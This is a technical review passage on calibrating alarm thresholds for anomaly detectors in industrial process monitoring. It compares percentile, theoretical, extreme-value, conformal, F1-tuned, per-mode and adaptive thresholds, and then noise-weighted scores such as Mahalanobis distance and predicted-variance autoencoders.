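A small calibration set cannot support a low rate. Suppose the threshold is the largest of $m$ independent errors. Its real false-alarm rate is above $\alpha$ only if all $m$ errors happened to miss the top share $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, engineers need

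$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, which gives these minimum sizes:

| False-alarm rate to guarantee | Independent normal samples | Time at one sample every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 days |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 104 days |

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) derives this formula for visual inspection and applies it to a calibration set of 150 normal items. A set of that size supports no false-alarm rate below 2%. Even setting the threshold at the largest of the 150 errors gives only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

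Any finite calibration set leaves the real false-alarm rate partly to chance, because data from another week would have given a different threshold. If the threshold is the $\ell$-th largest of $n$ independent errors, with $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, the real rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains. With 1,000 errors and a target of 0.1%, the rate averages 0.1%, but one plant in 20 would exceed 0.3%. With 10,000 errors, nine plants in ten would have a rate between 0.05% and 0.16%. Less strict targets are easier to meet. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) calculates that 1,000 scores and a target of about 4% give a real rate between 3% and 5% about 90% of the time.

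These figures all assume independent errors, but successive errors in a plant are usually correlated. When flags come in runs of 20, as in an earlier example, 2,995 samples contain roughly as much information about the tail as 150 independent ones. The plant would then need about three weeks of normal data for a rate of 0.1%, rather than 25 hours. Strong correlation is not unusual in monitoring. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examined the scores of machine-learning models that keep adjusting themselves during use. Successive scores in the reference data had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98, and 11 to 62 of them contained as much information about the average as one independent score.

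A threshold set at a percentile of the healthy reconstruction errors controls false alarms, but it does not depend on the errors that faults produce. On some of the bearing data in *TPA-AD* (2026), many windows with real faults had low errors, so a high-percentile threshold would miss them however much calibration data the engineers had.

### Limits from the theory of the noise

When there are too few normal samples to estimate the threshold directly, a theoretical distribution of the error can supply it. For PCA, the distribution of the squared error depends on the variances $\lambda_j$ of normal data along the components that the model leaves out. Two standard approximations use only the sums $\theta_i = \sum_j \lambda_j^i$ for $i = 1, 2, 3$.

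One of them, due to Box, uses a rescaled chi-squared distribution with the same mean and variance as the error:

$$T = g\,\chi^2_{h,\alpha}, \qquad g = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_1^2}{\theta_2}$$

Here $\chi^2_{h,\alpha}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $h$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The other approximation is Jackson and Mudholkar's. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) gives the formula, which simplifies to

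$$T = \theta_1\left[1 + h_0\left(z_\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{2\theta_2}}{\theta_1} - (1-h_0)\,\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1^2}\right)\right]^{1/h_0}, \qquad h_0 = 1 - \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\theta_1\theta_3}{\theta_2^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$.

In the 20-sensor plant all 15 variances are equal, so for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% Box's limit is exact, at 37.7, and Jackson and Mudholkar's is 37.8. The two differ widely in the earlier case of one component too few, where one remaining variance is ten times the others and the correct threshold is about 124. Box's limit is 98, which produces false alarms in 0.4% of normal samples. Jackson and Mudholkar's is 224, which produces almost no false alarms but misses much larger faults. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012)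 reports that the two limits agree when $\theta_2^2$ is close to $\theta_1\theta_3$, which it describes as uncommon, and recommends Box's. With one component too few, $\theta_2^2$ is only half of $\theta_1\theta_3$, and neither limit is accurate.

An autoencoder has no left-out components with variances to add up, but engineers can still fit Box's distribution by matching the mean and variance of the errors themselves, as *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* does for its squared prediction error. The fit relies on the tail having a chi-squared shape.

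All of these limits also assume that readings are normally distributed and independent over time. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) applies its method to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used as a benchmark, whose readings are strongly autocorrelated. The paper describes setting a valid threshold as the main additional challenge. Including two or three earlier readings of each variable in the model did not capture most of the autocorrelation, so the researchers included five. In one study of power grids, correlated noise raised the false-alarm rate of a chi-squared test, which uses a theoretical limit, to 22%.

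*OperAItor* sets the threshold for each of its two statistics at the larger of the theoretical 99% limit and the 99th percentile of the training values. This makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive but protects against a theoretical limit that is too low, although the percentile still comes from training data.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a compromise between a raw percentile and a full theory of the noise. Engineers choose a high cut-off $u$, such as the 98th percentile of the calibration errors, and look at the amounts by which larger errors exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if $u$ is high enough. It has a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\xi$, where a positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail. With $p_u$ as the share of errors above $u$, the threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is

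$$T = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

When $\xi$ is close to zero, the threshold becomes $u + \beta \ln(p_u/\alpha)$. The formula can give a threshold for false-alarm rates far below $1/n$, where no empirical percentile exists.

The drawback is that the alarm threshold is sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose the 20-sensor plant has 10,000 independent calibration errors and a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The cut-off is about 28.3, 200 errors lie above it, and $\beta$ is about 3.3. With so few excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, so estimates of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 are all plausible.

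| Estimated shape $\xi$ | Threshold | Real false-alarm rate (target 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 41.8 | 0.024% |
| 0 | 45.7 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 51.3 | 0.0007% |

In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) measured how closely the false-alarm rates of such thresholds matched the promised rates on seven public data sets. The score was the improbability of a sample under a statistical model of the normal data, rather than a reconstruction error.

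| Data set | Variables | Measured rate, 1% promised | Measured rate, 0.1% promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Mail traffic | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Space shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

The thresholds worked well with up to 16 variables but failed at 64, where the measured false-alarm rate was 12 times the promised 0.1%. Asadi attributes this to the statistical model, which becomes less accurate with more variables. The thresholds also came from the scores of the training data, about 3,000 samples for the scanned digits, and errors on separate calibration data might have given a better result. On the pen-written digits, the threshold kept the promised 0.1% rate but detected only 1% of the anomalies.

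The cut-off must also be chosen. If it is too low, the Pareto shape does not fit, and if it is too high, few excesses remain. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reviews ways to automate the choice, including tests of fit at a series of cut-offs. The usual tests are valid only for unrounded data, and serial correlation weakens them further, but plant readings are often both rounded and correlated. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which works with photographs of products such as pills and circuit boards, uses the 90th percentile as its cut-off and a target of 1%. In its simulations and image tests, the detection rate collapsed at much lower targets.

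*FourStat* also describes a variant that fits a distribution to the largest score in each block of data. If a block is much longer than a typical disturbance, a run of high errors counts about once, which reduces the effect of autocorrelation. The false-alarm rate is then naturally defined as the share of blocks with a false alarm, so a 1% rate with one-day blocks means a false alarm roughly every 100 days.

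### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adds a proof to the percentile method. Take $n$ calibration errors and one new error, all from normal operation, and suppose that the order in which they arose carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, so it is one of the $k$ largest with a probability of $k/(n+1)$. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, turn the rank into a p-value:

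$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : E_i \ge E_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator of the p-value $p$ is one plus the number of calibration errors at least as large as the new error. If the detector raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any model, any distribution of errors, and any number of calibration errors.

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration errors. The earlier table lists a larger number, 2,995, because that many samples give 95% confidence in the threshold from one particular calibration set, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a plant might have collected.

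A small calibration set also leads to missed detections, as *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out. Suppose only 0.05% of normal errors are larger than the error of an abnormal reading. If the normal distribution were known exactly, a detector set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate would always flag that reading. With 999 calibration errors, it flags the reading only if none of them is larger, which has a 61% chance.

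Hennhöfer and colleagues also use p-values to limit a different quantity, the share of alarms that are false. On the space shuttle data, they set a limit of 20% and measured 18%, while detecting 99% of the anomalies. They judged the test data as one batch, but a plant has to decide on each reading as it arrives, and the procedures for that are more conservative.

The rank argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Time series violate this assumption in two ways. Successive errors resemble each other, so the errors just before a reading help predict its error. The plant also changes over time, so later errors may come from a different distribution.

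Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, measured how the false-alarm rate changed between years at a small working water-treatment plant used for security tests. Their model reconstructs the plant's signals, and its score is the increase in error from one ten-second window to the next. They promised a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and measured 0.1% on data from 2015, the same year as the training and calibration data. On normal data from 2017, the same threshold produced about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. Even for 2015 they could not promise less than 0.1%, because the calibration set was too small and the assumption behind the promised rate became less plausible in the extreme tail. They cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for industry, a standard that would require a rate of about 0.0001%.

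Recalibrating the detector with data from 2017 brought its false-alarm rate on 2019 data back to the target, but it no longer detected the attacks staged in 2019 effectively. Retraining the model on the plant's physical signals from 2017 had the same outcome, so a correct false-alarm rate does not show that a detector still works. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant's configuration had changed.

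Calibrating on whole runs weakens the assumption. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, smooth the score over time and keep only its maximum in each run of a robot. Readings within a run may then depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The guarantee then applies to the false-alarm rate per run, and the number of calibration runs limits how low that rate can be. Calibrating on all ten normal runs at PUR-1 would support no rate below one run in 11, or about 9%. Ward and colleagues warn that wear, sensor drift or a new operator can still invalidate the guarantee.

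Another way is to give some past errors more weight than others. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a bound on the false-alarm probability for weights $w_i$ between zero and one:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ measures how much the probabilities change when the new error swaps places with past error $i$, and it is zero if the errors are exchangeable. Small weights on unrepresentative errors reduce the penalty, but they raise the smallest usable false-alarm rate to $1/(1+\sum_j w_j)$. If each error counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to about 100 and the smallest usable rate is about 1%. To reach 0.1%, the weights have to fade ten times more slowly, so older and perhaps outdated errors keep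 their influence. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from the data, favouring past periods with a similar distribution of errors. Nobody can observe $d_i$, so the penalty is unknown in practice.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) lists further theoretical work on the problem, including a proof that ordinary conformal calibration still works under many kinds of dependence, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Slow correlation in a stable plant therefore harms the method less than a lasting change in the plant does.

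### Thresholds tuned on known faults

Many studies choose the threshold with the help of labelled faults, by maximising the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of abnormal samples that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of abnormal samples it misses. At SAFARI-1, Kgolobe and colleagues tried thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the normal errors and kept the one with the highest F1 on profiles that included known abnormal ones. Such a range fixes the false-alarm rate on those normal profiles between 1% and 10% in advance.

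A new plant has no recorded faults for tuning the threshold. Even when a plant has them, the threshold with the highest F1 depends on how common faults are in the test data. Of the radiation monitor's four thresholds from 110 to 140 counts, 110 has the highest F1 if 27% of the intervals come from a leak, with false alarms in 15% of normal intervals. If one interval in 10,000 comes from a leak, 140 has the highest F1, and its false-alarm rate is 0.006%.

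Ogunsusi (2023), in *From Patterns to Threats*, trained an autoencoder on normal network traffic from industrial devices and chose the threshold on separate validation data in which 27% of samples were attacks. The detector then had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of 73%, and 96% of its flags were correct. If only one sample in 10,000 were an attack, 0.6% of its flags would be correct at the same false-alarm and detection rates.

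Tuning the threshold on the test data is even worse. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) first derived a threshold of 0.0189 from the 99th percentile of normal errors, which should flag about two of its 229 images of sound fabric. For its results it used 0.00245, chosen on the same images it was evaluated on. The detector found all 20 defects but flagged 49.3% of the sound images. The paper acknowledges that the perfect detection rate is not an independent estimate. Its design tolerates some false alarms because a second stage examines every flagged image.

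F1 can also favour a detector that misses most events. In the water-treatment data, a single attack accounts for more than 40% of the abnormal samples. An ordinary autoencoder with an F1-maximising threshold scored 0.72 while detecting only five of 41 attacks. Koistinen and colleagues compared the two ways of setting a threshold for their own model:

| Signals | Threshold | F1 | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected, of 41 |
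|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Highest F1 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Physical measurements | Conformal, 0.1% promised | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Network traffic with message contents | Highest F1 | 0.74 | 0.6% | 16 |
| Network traffic with message contents | Conformal, 0.1% promised | 0.02 | 0.1% | 22 |

The conformal version detected more attacks with fewer false alarms, yet its F1 was close to zero, because it raises an alarm when the error jumps and then none for the rest of the attack. The score also changed from the error to its increase, so the threshold alone does not explain the gain. An error that rises slowly, as with a drifting sensor, would barely affect that score. In five of the 20 detections on physical measurements, the alarm pointed to the wrong component, so some of these detections may be due to chance.

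### One threshold for each operating mode

All the methods so far assume that normal errors have one distribution. Suppose the 20-sensor plant spends 90% of its time at full power and 10% in a mode where the noise has twice the standard deviation, which makes the errors four times as large. A single threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% is then about 122. Almost all the false alarms occur in the noisy mode, where the rate is 1%, ten times the intended rate. At full power the threshold is more than three times too high, and a faulty sensor has to be off by about $12\sigma$, instead of $5.6\sigma$, before the detector flags half the samples. Separate thresholds of 37.7 at full power and 151 in the noisy mode keep the rate at 0.1% in both.

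In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, which can make two liquid products in different proportions, to compare separate autoencoders for three production modes with one autoencoder trained on all three. Each separate model had a threshold at the 95th percentile of its mode's errors, while the joint model had a single threshold for all modes. Across 28 kinds of fault, the average AUC was 0.72 for the separate models and 0.68 for the joint model.

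The difference was larger when the plant switched modes and the monitor did not receive the new mode. The separate models flagged every such switch, while the joint model flagged as few as two out of nine, largely because it had learned all three modes as normal. The test shows how much a detector gains from information about which mode the plant should be in, provided that information is correct. It does not isolate the effect of the thresholds, because each mode also had its own model. A 95th percentile is also a loose limit, because at one sample every three minutes it allows about 24 false flags a day.

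Separate thresholds require more data because each mode needs its own 2,995 independent samples for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A plant that starts up twice a year may take decades to collect them for its startup mode. Sánchez and colleagues avoid splitting the data. In their simulated aircraft engines, which have six operating conditions, a small network predicts each sensor's healthy reading from three operating settings, and the autoencoder receives only the difference between the actual and predicted readings. This removes shifts in the average between conditions. If the noise also differs between conditions, the threshold still has to vary with it, as Singh and colleagues' thresholds do for each noise level.

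### Thresholds that follow the data

A plant can also update the threshold as new reconstruction errors arrive. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrain their detectors each month on the previous month's data from two European Space Agency missions, and recalculate the threshold with a generalised Pareto fit. They aim for an exceedance probability of 1% but state that this is not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The detectors flagged 2.3% of normal samples on one mission and 19.9% on the other.

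Part of the excess may come from a later step, which merges alarms less than six hours apart into one event. The threshold's slow adjustment could also contribute. Each new threshold is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the fresh estimate, so if normal errors doubled, the threshold would take about 14 months to make half the needed increase, and the second mission has only 40 months of data.

Faster adjustment has its own cost. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a monitor that corrects its threshold $q_t$ after every reading:

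$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the reading raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, and each step without an alarm lowers it by $\eta\alpha$. The threshold's net change is therefore $\eta$ times the number of alarms beyond the target. If the threshold stays within some range, the alarm rate must approach $\alpha$ in the long run, whatever the readings are. The proof does not assume exchangeability, so the rate also returns to $\alpha$ during a fault.

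If a fault raises the error by a constant amount $\delta$, the threshold also rises by $\delta$ and then stops, so the fault causes about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. Atarmla simulated this with a target rate of 10%, $\eta = 0.05$ and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one. After a sudden fault of four standard deviations, the alarm rate peaked at 26%, then fell back to its target while the fault was still present.

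A fault that grows by $c$ at each step is harder to notice because the alarm rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$, which depends on how fast the fault grows, not on its size. In the simulation, the alarm rate never exceeded 14% for a fault that grew slowly to eight standard deviations, twice the size of the sudden one. Atarmla then added another detector that reports a fault when the alarm rate over the last 400 steps exceeds 14.5%. Each figure comes from 40 simulated runs.

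| Growth per step, in standard deviations | Caught if the fault stops at 4 | Caught if it stops at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.00125 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.00175 | 100% | 100% |

At one step every 30 seconds, the slowest of these faults takes about a week to reach 16 standard deviations. By then, a fixed threshold would flag nearly every sample.

Because the threshold keeps correcting itself, the alarm rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. The additional detector that monitors this rate can therefore use a tighter limit. With 800-step windows and the tighter limit, it caught faults growing by 0.0008 and 0.0006 per step in every run. With a limit that assumes independent alarms, it caught the 0.0008 faults in 12% of runs and the 0.0006 faults in none. Neither limit produced false reports.

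However, no detector can reliably catch a fault that grows slowly enough for normal drift to hide it. If engineers want few false alarms under any harmless drift of up to $v$ per step in either direction, a fault that grows by up to $2v$ per step can go undetected at any size. A plant whose error drifts down by $v$ while a fault pushes it up by $2v$ produces the same readings as a healthy plant whose error drifts up by $v$, so a rule that rarely raises an alarm in the healthy plant must rarely raise one in the faulty plant too. This is a worst case, and a detector can do better if normal drift mostly goes one way or the engineers know its cause.

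The experiments used a single simulated score and a target false-alarm rate far above what a plant would accept, but the arithmetic of the adjustment holds for any target. After the slow fault, the threshold had risen by about eight standard deviations. Plotting it next to its original value would have revealed the change, but not whether a fault or harmless ageing caused it. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* recommends recalibrating on known occasions, such as after maintenance or a change of material, using data from the new conditions. The threshold then stays fixed between recalibrations.

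| Method | What it assumes | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus $k$ standard deviations | Normally distributed errors | A few hundred normal errors | Several times the promised false alarms, because of the long upper tail |
| Percentile of calibration errors | Future errors resemble calibration errors | 2,995 independent errors for 0.1% at 95% confidence | Unreliable rate when errors are few or correlated |
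| Chi-squared or Jackson-Mudholkar limit | Independent Gaussian noise and, usually, a linear model | Variances of the left-out components | Limit far too low or too high when the noise or the model differs from the theory |
| Generalised Pareto tail | Regular tail above the cut-off | Some hundreds of independent errors above the cut-off | Small errors in the fitted shape grow during extrapolation |
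| Conformal calibration | Exchangeable errors | At least 999 errors for 0.1% | Rate rises when the plant changes |
| Highest F1 | Labelled faults as common as in service | Recorded faults | Threshold suits the test data and not the plant |
| One threshold per operating mode | The monitor knows the current mode | A full calibration set for each mode | Too little data for rare modes |
| Continuously adapting threshold | Slow changes are harmless | A running stream of errors | Slow faults become part of normal operation |

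## Does a model of the noise separate faults from normal variation?

A separate threshold for each operating mode adapts the alarm limit to the noise, but the score is still a plain sum of squared residuals, in which a noisy sensor usually outweighs a precise one. A model of the noise lets engineers compare each residual with the size that noise normally gives it, so a small residual on a precise sensor can count for more than a large one on a noisy sensor.

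### What the squared error takes for granted

Suppose each reading equals its reconstruction plus independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ for sensor $i$. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a set of readings is under this model:

$$-\ln p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2\right] + \text{constant}$$

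If every sensor has the same $\sigma$ at all times, the logarithms in the Gaussian negative log-likelihood are constant, and the rest of the sum is $nE/2\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of terms and $E$ is the mean squared error. The readings with the largest errors are then the least probable. If the noise differs between sensors or over time, a fault can be less probable than a normal reading and still have a smaller error. In *MSS-PAE*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe constant, independent noise as extremely rare in practice.

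Scaling the readings before training does not solve this, because it divides each sensor's readings by their whole normal spread, not just the noise. If a coolant temperature varies by 5 °C as the power changes and its sensor has noise of 0.1 °C, the noise after scaling is 0.02. If another sensor measures a quantity that hardly changes, nearly all its spread is noise, so its noise after scaling is close to one.

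Noise can also change over time. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Normal weekday readings vary widely and cause false alarms, while a little activity on a Sunday is abnormal but adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Similarly, they found that in an autoencoder trained on all ten handwritten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a one or a nine but low for a two or an eight.

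### Dividing by the noise

An invented pipe has two pressure sensors, A next to a pump and B further along. The model does not follow the ripples from the pump, so they remain in the residuals. In normal operation these have a standard deviation of 0.3 bar at A and 0.1 bar at B, and a correlation of 0.8. The first correction divides each residual $r_i = x_i - \hat{x}_i$ by its own standard deviation before squaring:

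$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The second also uses the correlation. If $r$ is the list of residuals and $C$ their covariance matrix in normal operation, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = r^{\top} C^{-1} r$$

Without correlation, $D^2$ equals $S$. For two sensors with scaled residuals $z_A$ and $z_B$ and correlation $\rho$, $D^2$ is $(z_A^2 - 2\rho z_A z_B + z_B^2)/(1-\rho^2)$.

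| Moment | Residuals at A and B, in bar | Mean squared error | $S$ | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ripple, no fault | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.200 | 8 | 4.4 |
| B reads 0.4 bar too high | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.080 | 16 | 44 |
| Weak ripple, B reads 0.3 bar too low | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.065 | 5 | 23 |

The harmless ripple has a larger mean squared error than either fault. Dividing the residuals by their standard deviations ranks the first fault above the ripple, and using the correlation ranks the second above it too. A ripple raises both readings together, so a high A with a low B is suspicious even when neither residual is large. With Gaussian noise, $D^2$ exceeds 13.8 in one normal moment out of 1,000. A threshold of 13.8 would catch both faults and ignore the ripple, whose $D^2$ is exceeded in about one normal moment in nine.

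The covariance matrix has to be accurate, though. For 100 sensors it has 5,050 separate entries, all estimated from calibration data, and the distance is most sensitive in the directions where normal residuals vary least. If the correlation in the pipe fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after a pump repair and the standard deviations stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.4%.

PCA residuals cannot vary in the directions that the model keeps, so $C$ has no inverse, and engineers invert it only in the remaining directions. In the plant with 20 equally noisy sensors, the result is the ordinary squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, so the correction has no benefit there.

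### A variance for every reading

A fixed standard deviation is wrong whenever the noise depends on what the plant is doing. A neural network can instead have two outputs for each reading, a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, both computed from the compressed input. Engineers train it to minimise the negative log-likelihood and use the same quantity as the score:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln\sigma_i^2\right]$$

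Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term, and the logarithm keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere.

Suppose the noise in the pipe doubles during start-up, to 0.6 bar at A and 0.2 bar at B, and a normal ripple leaves residuals of 1.2 and 0.4 bar. This calculation ignores the correlation because the networks described below treat readings as independent. With the fixed standard deviations, $S$ is 32 for this ripple and 16 for a fault of 0.4 bar at B during full power. With the correct variances, the ripple's $S$ falls to 8. Its likelihood score is 1.9 and the fault's is 4.5, so the fault now scores higher than the ripple.

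The logarithm also raises the score of every start-up reading, however normal. In this example, a single threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at full power gives 0.4% during start-up. With 20 independent sensors whose noise doubles, a threshold set the same way would flag about 61% of normal start-up readings. Scoring by the first term alone or using a separate threshold for each mode avoids this. Tan and colleagues weight the first term by $\alpha$ and the logarithm by $1-\alpha$. They recommend a high $\alpha$ when normal data contain several patterns, and a low one when outliers have contaminated the training data.

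A correct variance also makes some faults harder to detect. During start-up, the 0.4 bar fault at B has an $S$ of 4, and about 14% of normal start-up readings score higher. If the start-up noise is really that large, the fault is hard to distinguish from it in a single reading. But a network may also predict a large variance because it reconstructs start-up badly, in which case a better model could detect the fault.

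Goodge and colleagues adjust the score without estimating a variance. They take a new sample's reconstruction error and subtract the median error of the training samples whose compressed representations are closest to its own. A second part of the score rises when few training samples are nearby. The subtraction corrects for the typical error in each region but not for the spread of errors, and their plot shows that errors vary more among normal samples where the typical error is high.

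### Bayesian autoencoders

Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2021) made an early attempt to use predicted noise in industrial monitoring in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*. A Bayesian autoencoder uses many plausible sets of network weights instead of one. They approximated this with ten networks, each held close to its own random starting weights. Disagreement between the reconstructions measures uncertainty about the model, and the networks' predicted variance is meant to measure noise in the data.

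The data came from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors and 60-second working cycles. Yong and colleagues trained the networks on 70% of the cycles with a healthy cooler. They tested the networks on the remaining healthy cycles, on cycles with the cooler at 20% and 3% efficiency, and on healthy cycles to which they had added noise or a constant offset of 5% to 25% in one sensor at a time.

The predicted noise did not rise as Yong and colleagues injected more noise, although they had expected it to. It rose sharply when the cooler degraded, which affected several sensors at once. The researchers could not explain this and suggested disturbing several sensors together. A likely reason is that the network learns from training data how much noise goes with each operating condition, rather than measuring the noise in the current reading. These networks compress each cycle to three numbers, which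 noise in one of 17 sensors may hardly change. Tan and colleagues add that the predicted variance is no longer meaningful once the compressed numbers leave the range of the training data.

This failure is partly useful for detection. When a sensor becomes noisier, its residuals grow, and the score rises if the predicted variance stays the same. If the predicted variance rose with the injected noise, it would hide the deteriorating sensor. The cooler result points to the opposite danger, because a fault that raises the predicted variance reduces the weight of its own residuals, and only the logarithm term in the score can then offset that reduction.

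Later work has mostly kept the predicted variance and dropped the Bayesian methods. Tan and colleagues used a single network that outputs a reconstruction and a variance for each reading. On artificial data with two separate groups of points, both their network and an ordinary autoencoder reconstructed parts of the gap between the groups well, a weakness that Bouman and Heskes had also found. But the predicted variance was low in the gap, so dividing by it enlarged the small errors there and the likelihood-based anomaly score was high. Across 32 public data sets, weighting the two terms of the score and comparing the reconstruction with the average of each sample's neighbours improved performance by 41% relative to the best competing method. However, the weight $\alpha$ was chosen using validation data with labelled outliers, which a new plant would not have.

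### Solar heating systems

The fullest test on operating equipment is in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues, 2025). The test used PaSTS, a public data set from 83 domestic systems that heat water with solar collectors, covering 39,878 days at one reading a minute. The data contain many faults because they came from the manufacturer's service team. The study included eight signals from each system: five temperatures, the flow, and the control signals for the pump and for frost protection.

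The built-in fault detection had missed many faults, so two of the manufacturer's engineers re-examined part of the data and relabelled 2,170 days in 29 systems from fault-free to faulty. Early versions of two of the competing models had selected days for them to examine, which may favour those models, although the engineers judged the days from the raw readings alone.

Ebmeier and colleagues trained on 30 mostly faultless systems, validated on nine others and tested on the remaining 44. Their main model is a variational autoencoder with LSTM layers. It takes in a whole day in half-hour pieces and predicts a mean and a variance for every signal in every minute. They compared it with PCA and with the same kind of network trained on squared error. For that network and one version of PCA, they rescaled the residuals by their normal average and spread for each signal and minute of the day.

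All scores are per day. The first column of results uses the threshold with the highest F1 on the test days. The second and third columns average the F1 over the systems. For the second, the researchers chose each system's threshold using the other 43 systems. For the third, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal validation data.

| Model | F1 over all days | Average F1 per system | Average F1 per system, threshold from normal data |
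|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, plain error | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| PCA, rescaled error | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Autoencoder, rescaled error | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Autoencoder, predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Rescaling alone improved PCA considerably. The predicted variance helped most when a threshold had to work on an unfamiliar system, probably because it makes scores from differently operated systems comparable. With all days pooled, rescaled PCA had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve than the new model, and their AUCs did not differ significantly. With the original labels, the average F1 per system was 0.30 for the new model and 0.28 for rescaled PCA, which was also not a significant difference.

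At the best thresholds, the autoencoder flagged 72% of the faulty days and 2.8% of the normal ones, compared with 68% and 2.2% for rescaled PCA. Some of its higher detection rate therefore comes from a threshold that allows more false alarms. At a rate of 2.8%, a service team watching 44 healthy systems would receive more than one false alarm a day on average.

In a further experiment, Ebmeier and colleagues separated the effect of the predicted variance on training from its effect on the score. Scoring the same trained networks by likelihood instead of squared error raised the average F1 per system from 0.33 to 0.46. For networks whose means had been trained on squared error, the same change raised it from 0.34 to 0.43. With the plain likelihood, a network learns little from readings to which it assigns a large variance, and training this way gave the worst detection of all the settings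 they tried. To restore part of the weight of those readings, they multiplied each term of the loss by the predicted standard deviation, treated as a constant.

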